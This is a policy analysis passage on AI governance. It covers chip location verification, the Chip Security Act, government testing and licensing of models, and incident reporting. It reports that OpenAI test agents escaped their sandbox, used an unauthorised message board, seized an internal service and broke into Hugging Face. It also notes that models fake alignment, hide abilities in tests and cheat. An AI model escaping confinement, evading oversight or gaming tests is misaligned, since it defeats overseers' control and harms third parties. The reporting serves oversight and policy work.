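Reports are least likely to cover chips whose owners have something to hide. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and all of them ran together at 40 per cent of that speed, they could finish a training run at the Californian threshold in about a week. The chips are almost certainly too scattered for that, and the estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Nvidia, whose chips are at the centre of the trade, accepts that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national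 security*).

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Methods differ a good deal in cost and in how easily an owner can cheat.

### Registers, inspections and owners' word

A register of sales lists each chip's serial number, its buyer and where the buyer will use it. Officials can use the register to see which chips to look for, but not to locate a missing one. Keeping it accurate is hard because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

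An inspector then has to compare the register with what is actually in the data centre, which can be done by checking a random sample of chips. If a tenth of the registered chips are missing, checking 30 at random will reveal at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred is missing, checking 30 will fail to reveal the loss about three times in four, and the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. Inspectors also have to travel, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has few inspectors to send. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

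Owners can also attest to where their chips are. A large American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia has good reason to be truthful, because a false statement could cost it far more than the chips are worth. A small reseller has much less to lose, because it can close and reopen under another name.

In the remaining method, a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip and times the reply. Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed whether this method and the alternatives were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and Feldgoise described the results to Tavenner. Only physical inspection and timed signals met all four criteria. Inspections by video or post, inventory software and satellite positioning did not. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more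 diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. They would still keep inspectors to follow up suspicious cases.

### How timed signals locate a chip

The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

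Slow equipment, a roundabout cable route and deliberate stalling all add time, so they can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. But radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a private radio link could respond faster than fibre allows. A cautious official would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km.

Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would need at least 26 milliseconds by fibre or about 17 by radio. A reply in 5 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out, but one in 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a slow network in Singapore. The method is therefore better at clearing honest owners than at proving that somebody has moved a chip.

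Using servers in several cities can narrow down a chip's position, since the chip must lie within range of all of them. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 20 miles and back in a third of a millisecond, so the server has to be close and the chip has to respond very quickly. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

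The key is the weak point. An owner who copies it out of the chip can put it in a cheap device in Singapore, which will answer correctly while the chip works elsewhere. Copying the key is hard if the hardware is well made, and according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, timed signals are much harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. An owner can also disconnect the chip. Officials will notice the missing reply only if they have a register showing that the chip should have answered, which is a good reason to combine the two, as IAPS suggests. But chips also stop replying when they break, and some customers keep their networks offline for security, so a missing reply justifies little more than a visit.

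### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options: periodic on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, timed signals, and other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves.

The bill has been weakened and its deadlines extended since lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, compares the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The deadline for the first requirement moved from 180 days after enactment to one year. An assessment of stronger mechanisms would take two years instead of one. The Secretary would then have up to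 two more years to require them, and could decide not to. Any such requirement might therefore not come until about four years after enactment.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could hide the evidence before the inspectors come. That seems right, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its rules without Congress.

A later change to the reporting duty may matter more. The March text obliged the department to write a rule requiring someone to report any chip that fails its check. A June version, offered as an amendment to the House defence bill, provides only that the rule "may" include this duty (House Rules Committee, 2026). If the rule omits it, a company could run every check, find that a thousand chips had stopped responding, and not report them.

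The annual defence bill is the act's most likely route into law, because Congress almost always passes it. In July the Senate's version looked set to include the act and two other chip bills, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. In mid-November all three bills were still under consideration, and Rehman expected the final text in December. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to leave such measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the chip industry. If negotiators leave the act out, it will have to pass on its own before this Congress ends.

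### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster added that the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions.

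A bill supporter's account of a private conversation is weak evidence, but Nvidia's later conduct is consistent with it. On 30 November the company announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News points out that the company gave no starting date and didn't explain what would happen to a customer that refused.

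The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that working prototypes of location checks already run on Nvidia's H100, an older chip. It complains that trade associations want the technology proven at global scale before anyone can deploy it at that scale. The complaint is fair, but 100,000 chips in the hands of willing customers show little about how the tool would perform against smugglers. Fleet Intelligence relies on reports that the chip itself signs, and Voltgrid News relays warnings that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

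Only part of the bill could be called infeasible. Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would decide which option to require, so it could settle for audits, which accountants and inspectors have long carried out. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that a government could put in place in about a year, the same period the March text allows. The department's freedom to choose makes the act feasible, but it also makes the results less predictable. If the department accepts the easiest option for everyone, the act may mostly produce certificates, with very few timed signals.

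### What works today and what needs new chips

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms that might help determine chips' location and activity, and rates how close each is to use. Several of the monitoring mechanisms need no new hardware.

| Mechanism | What officials could learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
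|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Works today | Misses privately owned data centres |
| Electricity monitoring | That a large computing site is running | Works today for rough detection | Cannot by itself tell AI from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training an AI model | Works today if the owner cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against evasion |
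| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near term | A customer can split its work between providers |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research and development | No working prototype of a secure version |

The classifying software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but most of its alarms could still be false if violations are rare. Suppose a government has banned training and 10 of 1,000 large clusters are breaking the ban. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time for both compliant and non-compliant clusters, it will flag 9 or 10 of the violators and about 50 compliant clusters. More than four in five alarms would be false. That is good enough for choosing where to send inspectors, but much too inaccurate for switching anything off automatically.

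Counting operations securely is the hard part. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. One alternative spreads 10,000 small security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not the obstacle. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it would check everything that enters or leaves the main chip. Nobody has established how much this would slow the chip down.

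Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Ansari suggests holding them to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering leaves visible evidence, so they don't have to be unbreakable.

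### The turnover argument

Chips sold without a built-in tracking mechanism stay outside the system for their working lives. They are the closest parallel in AI policy to long-lived power plants in climate policy. A coal-fired plant built a year before a strict carbon limit may run for decades, and the government must either tolerate it or pay to close it early.

Chips sold before a tracking rule starts are outside the system, but they eventually wear out or become obsolete. This takes longer when sales are growing fast, as they are now, because most chips in use are new. Suppose every chip lasts five years and sales grow 2.5-fold each year. If makers sold 100 units last year, they sold 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a stock of about 165. A rule that starts today leaves all 165 outside the system, and 140 of them still work three years later. A rule that starts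 next year leaves out about 412.

The bill's change from 180 days to one year makes a large difference to how many chips are sold before the deadline. If the stock of exported chips grows 2.5-fold a year, more than a third of those in use at the later deadline will have been sold during the extra six months.

The parallel with power plants is imperfect because a plant pollutes whenever it runs, while an untracked chip matters only if somebody later imposes a restriction and the chip's owner evades it. Software can also add some location checks to existing chips, as the H100 prototypes suggest, but Nvidia supports the signed reports behind Fleet Intelligence only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The turnover argument is therefore strongest for secure counting and remote licensing, weaker for timed signals, and weakest for registers and inspections, which can include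 any old chip that officials can find.

### How much this helps a later restriction

The Chip Security Act is designed to stop smuggling, which limits its value as preparation for future restrictions on AI. It covers only chips exported or transferred abroad. Most new AI computing power goes to the United States, so the act would not cover most of the chips subject to an American limit on training. Reporting rules could cover the large American sites. Tracking would matter if a developer responded to a limit by moving training abroad.

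Tracking would matter more under an international agreement, because each side would want to know how many chips the other had and where. A good register built years earlier would be hard to replace. The March text allows but doesn't require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make this compulsory, partly because the records could help verify a treaty. As a hedge, this is probably the cheapest improvement to the act that anyone has suggested, since officials cannot easily reconstruct a chip's sales history after three resellers have handled it. The register would still omit chips that China makes for itself.

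Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a more basic objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers, or it could be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct, so location checks need customer records beside them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a different approach to the same problem, with rules meant to stop people from evading its restrictions by using chips remotely. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

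### Privacy, security flaws and lost sales

A timed signal reveals only that a particular chip is probably within some distance of the server. The privacy risk comes from whatever else the software sends. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the health of a customer's chips, which is useful to the customer but could reveal how busy the chips are. A rule could limit mandatory reporting to the chip's identity and the timing of its reply.

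Any software that must answer an outside server also gives attackers a target. An attack on a location check would probably produce a false position or leak a list of data centres. A flaw in a mechanism that can disable chips would be far worse, because an attacker with one stolen key might shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI developers.

Lost sales are harder to assess. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that rushing in unproven features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies." But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects officials to approve more exports once they can check where chips go. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, who worries that the new export rules will slow honest business but would gladly adopt Fleet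 Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. This is only one reseller's view, but it suggests that buyers may accept tracking when they get something in return.

If a badly designed mandate led buyers to switch to Chinese chips, American companies would lose revenue. Officials could also end up able to locate a smaller share of the world's computing power than before, because those chips would be outside any American system.

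### From locating chips to licensing them

Foster has long wanted to do more than track chips. In 2025 he was planning a bill that would also stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now intends to introduce legislation in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to pass a check before connecting.

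Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would give a government much more power to restrict AI later than a register would. If chips needed a fresh licence every month, the government could limit training by declining to renew the licences of certain clusters. Smuggled chips would also stop working, with little need for the government to find them.

The potential harm from misuse rises just as much. A president in a trade dispute could threaten to turn off an ally's data centres, and foreign buyers know this, so the industry's warning about trust is far more convincing for licensing than for tracking. Congress could reduce the danger by letting officials locate chips but forbidding them to disable any without a new statute. Chip makers could still build in the licensing circuits and leave them inactive, which would avoid waiting years for older chips to be replaced if Congress later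 allowed officials to disable chips. But foreign buyers would have to trust that the circuits were inactive, and many would probably prefer chips without them.

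## The capacity to test and license models

A government can license AI models as well as chips, by testing each model and deciding whether its developer may release it. To do this, it needs trained staff, secure facilities, tests, standards for judging the results and a legal form for the licence. It could build this capacity without ever imposing a licensing regime, which is a law that forbids release without approval. In 2026, however, the United States moved part of the way from testing to licensing without passing any law.

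### The testers that exist

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still common. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald.

CAISI does this on very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. IFP, an American think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of CAISI, able to run basic evaluations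 and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. A new director lost the job within days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that it had been ordered to stop.

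In June, the House science committee approved a bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Under the bill, developers could make voluntary agreements with CAISI for classified and unclassified tests (House Science Committee, 2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but give it no new power over developers.

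The British institute is much better funded but also relies on developers' cooperation. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers the other two lack. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it using its own staff or outside experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers will be much more useful if the Commission can find enough people who know how to test a frontier model.

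### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary testing process for one danger, cyberattacks. It works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities.
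2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

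The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may not get the model until later. The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. CAISI has no leading role, and the agencies in charge only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST.

Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, collect several criticisms from their colleagues. The benchmarks cover hacking but not biological or chemical weapons. They may miss models that a company uses internally and never releases, which can be its most capable. Outside evaluators have no apparent role. "Up to" 30 days could mean a week, and outside evaluators given little time with a model have already struggled to reach firm conclusions.

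The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise tune their models to them, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear.

### How a request became something like a licence

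The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the voluntary process has already turned into government approval. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

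The order's clause declining to create licensing was still in force. But that clause only limits what the order authorises, so officials can still ask a company to wait. Companies also know from the export-control order against Fable 5 that the government has other powers it could use if they refuse.

This supports the fear that testing leads to licensing, but it doesn't show that a capable tester was the cause. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that the results had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. So the government was making these decisions with a tiny testing budget and paying little attention to its own tests. Keeping CAISI small would probably not prevent informal licensing, and it would leave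 officials less informed when they approve or block a model.

A voluntary test seems most likely to become a licence when officials hear about a release in advance, can threaten the developer with some other power and have no rules for how to decide. A statute could supply those rules by setting what the tester may ask for, how long it has and how a developer can appeal. That would make the capacity safer to build, though a future Congress could still require licences.

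### Audits and private assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would rely mostly on private assessors. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks |
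| Large frontier developer | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain an independent verification organisation |

Under the bill, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors. A separate yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and meets the bill's other requirements. A company with an undemanding framework could pass that audit easily, as long as the framework met the government's minimum requirements. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, and could see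 unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could consider an emergency order.

The bill sets a weak standard for safeguards. They are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If this means comparing expected benefits with expected harm, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass with a one in ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Few people would want a private company to decide for everyone else whether to take that risk. Congress could instead set a maximum acceptable risk, or have the Under Secretary set one, and leave the IVO to estimate whether a model exceeds it.

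Trahan has since revised the bill, but the new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the clearest example of a licensing regime among the bills now in Congress, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

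### A gate that depends on the tester

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes something between a voluntary test and a licence. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal agencies would also not use frontier models without a recognised evaluation.

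Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this gate restricts developers only to the extent that CAISI can test their models. For example, if CAISI had three teams that each needed a month to test a model, and the deadline were also a month, developers who submitted eight models in the same month could release five of them untested. A developer that expected a bad result could submit its model when CAISI was busy.

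Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline. That has its own risk. If Congress cut CAISI's budget, every release would be late, and a measure meant to restrict very little would become a general slowdown that nobody had voted for. Khan also suggests tying CAISI's funding to the number of models it has to test, which would reduce both problems.

Khan also objects that testing is not a real gate if the evaluator cannot withhold permission. She thinks publishing the findings and holding developers liable is workable for most harms. This approach is weakest for the worst harms, because neither measure would undo a catastrophe. That is a good argument for giving someone the power to stop a model, but it need not be the tester. Developers may share more with a tester that lacks this power, because it threatens them less.

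### Who should do the testing

Khan questions whether private assessors should do this work. Governments usually license them when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Officials could probably start sooner than a new private industry, and could use classified information about weapons more easily. Theo Bearman, a colleague whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, doubts that government evaluators alone could keep up with the number and speed of new models. Khan accepts that the number of assessments may grow, and that a mix of government and private assessors would then be reasonable.

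Developers also began letting outside assessors work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

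Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is comparable, but METR's staff have less authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank cannot ask them to leave. The limits on publication also matter more for a hedge than for ordinary research. Redacting a trade secret does little harm, but if open-weight models are only three to seven months behind, a two-month delay could use up much of the time in which a restriction would help. A company could keep its right to delay publication if the assessors were free to report their findings to the government immediately.

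| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor can see | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing | The government | What the developer volunteers, plus classified information | Officials, and the public only if they allow it |
| IVOs under the July FRONTIER Act | The developer, among licensed firms | Unredacted records at any time | The developer, and the Commerce Secretary if the danger is imminent |
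| Embedded assessors | The developer | Much of what an employee sees at Anthropic; an agreed scope at OpenAI | The public, after redactions and possibly a delay |

Assessors whom developers choose and pay have an incentive to be lenient. If the market is five developers paying similar fees, an IVO that serves all of them loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, and an IVO with a single client loses everything. Khan mentions the standard remedies of rotating assessors and having someone other than the developer select them. The FRONTIER Act would instead have Congress's auditors report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. That might reveal a problem but would not remove the incentive. The Under Secretary could remove it by collecting a fee from developers and assigning IVOs to them.

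CAISI doesn't depend on developers for money, but its recent history shows that a government tester can depend too much on the White House. An administration that wants American companies to succeed may not want to publish a worrying result about one of them. Having both government and private testers is therefore useful, provided each can publish results when the other does not.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would combine several of these features. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

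Private auditing is expanding sooner. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on AI safety that six companies signed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Khan wrote in June that there was no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI, so the first audits may not be very thorough.

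### What a licensing authority would need on its first day

Suppose Congress passed a law that immediately required approval for every new frontier model. The new licensing authority would need a definition of the models it covers, a procedure for applications and appeals, tests with a pass mark, staff to run them and a secure place to work. If any of these were missing, the authority would have to approve models blindly or delay them all.

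The legal parts are the quickest to prepare. Khan notes that reporting requirements could follow existing frameworks, such as SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. Officials could draft the forms, the appeal procedure and the licensing statute years in advance, at almost no cost.

Khan expects most of the difficulty to lie in recruiting experts and building computer systems approved for classified work, since evaluating a finished model needs far less computing power than training one. OpenAI's blueprint recommends the special hiring powers that Congress gave the programme to subsidise chip factories. These would speed up hiring but would not close the gap between government and industry pay. Many recruits would also come from the companies they test and might hope to return, so the authority would need rules on conflicts of interest. Joe O'Brien, in the IAPS collection, recommends a reserve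 of experts with existing security clearances whom the government could call on in an emergency. The reserve would cost little to maintain, since most of its members would keep their ordinary jobs.

The tests could take the longest to develop. Hacking is the easiest danger to measure, with tests like AISI's simulated company network, and tests for chemical risks are starting to catch up. In October, CAISI's partnership with Scale AI produced its first benchmark, DualChem, which is meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But there is no accepted way to measure whether a model might escape human control, or how close AI is to improving itself without people. More money would help, but nobody can say when tests for these dangers will be ready.

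The claim that this capacity makes a later restriction cheaper is convincing for some dangers and doubtful for others. Where tests work, they let a government restrict AI more narrowly. Khan reads a House draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, or $1 billion over ten years. Idling all of Anthropic's computing for six months would cost nearly $20 billion. If good tests let a government avoid one mistake that costly, CAISI would pay for itself as long as the chance of needing it was above 5 per cent. This assumes officials would follow the test results, which they apparently did not do with Fable 5. For loss of control, even a government with an excellent CAISI might have to choose between stopping everything above some size and stopping nothing.

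### Can tests predict danger?

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. If a model takes some harmful action once in every 10,000 tasks on average, a tester who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will take that action about 100 times a day. The tester would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

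More tasks won't help if the model behaves differently in tests. In experiments, models have already pretended to share their developers' aims, and a model that detects a test might hide an ability. Models also cheat, and according to NIST, CAISI has written about this on its research blog. A model that finds the answers to a hacking test online will look more dangerous than it is. Developers can also improve a model after its test by giving it better tools or more time to think.

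These problems are more serious for licensing than for the capacity to test. When officials license a model, they tell the public that it is acceptable, and tests often can't support that claim. A bad result is easier to rely on than a good one, as long as somebody has checked for cheating. If a model breaks into a simulated power company, officials have a reason to act whatever the other tests show. Testing is therefore a useful source of warnings, but officials should not stop watching a model after release because of a good result.

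### Do licences protect large companies?

A licence can protect established companies by making it harder for others to compete. Khan describes the audit and evaluation requirements in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just before it joins the frontier. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gives OpenAI's answer that the rules should cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable models. OpenAI is one of those laboratories, so people have reason to be suspicious when it asks for mandatory rules, but its answer is reasonable on direct costs. If an audit cost $10 million a year, a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending line would pay about 3 per cent of its yearly AI spending. That is ten times the share for a company at the $10 billion line, but it is unlikely to stop anyone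 from entering the market.

Delay would do more harm. A large developer that waits three months for approval can go on selling its existing models, while a start-up whose only model is awaiting approval earns nothing. This is a good reason to be wary of requiring approval before release, especially from an understaffed tester. It is a much weaker objection to building the capacity, because developers have to wait only if release requires approval.

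Large companies can also gain influence earlier, while the tests are being designed. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measures of self-improving AI together with the leading developers, using data they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's own standards. She accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over them. These safeguards would be easiest to arrange now, before any company's release depends on the test results.

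## Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

Testers find only the problems they think to look for, so officials also need developers and their employees to report what goes wrong inside the companies and in ordinary use.

Reports help a hedge by changing officials' estimate of how likely the danger is. A single alarming report can also be the warning that leads a government to restrict AI. Such a warning has to arrive quickly, while a good estimate depends more on how complete the reports are.

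Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that frontier models are dangerous enough to need a restriction. Suppose also that a developer seriously loses control of a model in 60 per cent of years if the models are that dangerous, and in 20 per cent if they aren't. If developers report every such incident, officials should raise their estimate to 25 per cent after a year with a report and lower it to about 5 per cent after a year without one. If only a third of the years with an incident produce a report, officials should still raise their estimate to 25 per cent after a report, but lower it only to about 9 per cent after a year without one. Incomplete reporting therefore makes a year without reports weaker evidence that a restriction is unnecessary, which should also matter to people who would rather wait before imposing one.

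### What the rules ask for

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Unauthorised access to weights or loss of control, if someone gets hurt; a catastrophe; some deception of the developer | The same | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | Unauthorised access to weights or loss of control, even if nobody gets hurt; a catastrophe; some deception of the developer |
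| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days by type of incident; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | None in the official summary |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | European AI Office | The new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation per day |

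The definitions probably matter more than the deadlines, which are the most visible difference between the state laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, the developer has to send little more than the date and a short summary.

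The rules also differ in who can see a report. Reports to California's emergency office are not public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, also requires the office to show reports on a company's internal use of its models only to staff with a specific need. European officials can share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act, the state attorneys general who receive reports could also sue for penalties, which may make developers more careful about what they write.

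### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human direction. The test measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards and confined them to computers that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and worked together without permission.

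OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

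Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. It told Hugging Face that day and published a first account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to publish any of this. A California emergency official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. One reason, according to KQED, is that the law excludes safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena are less sure that this exclusion applies, because it covers only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and nobody had designed this one to produce an attack on a real company. They think the hardest requirement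 to meet would be showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

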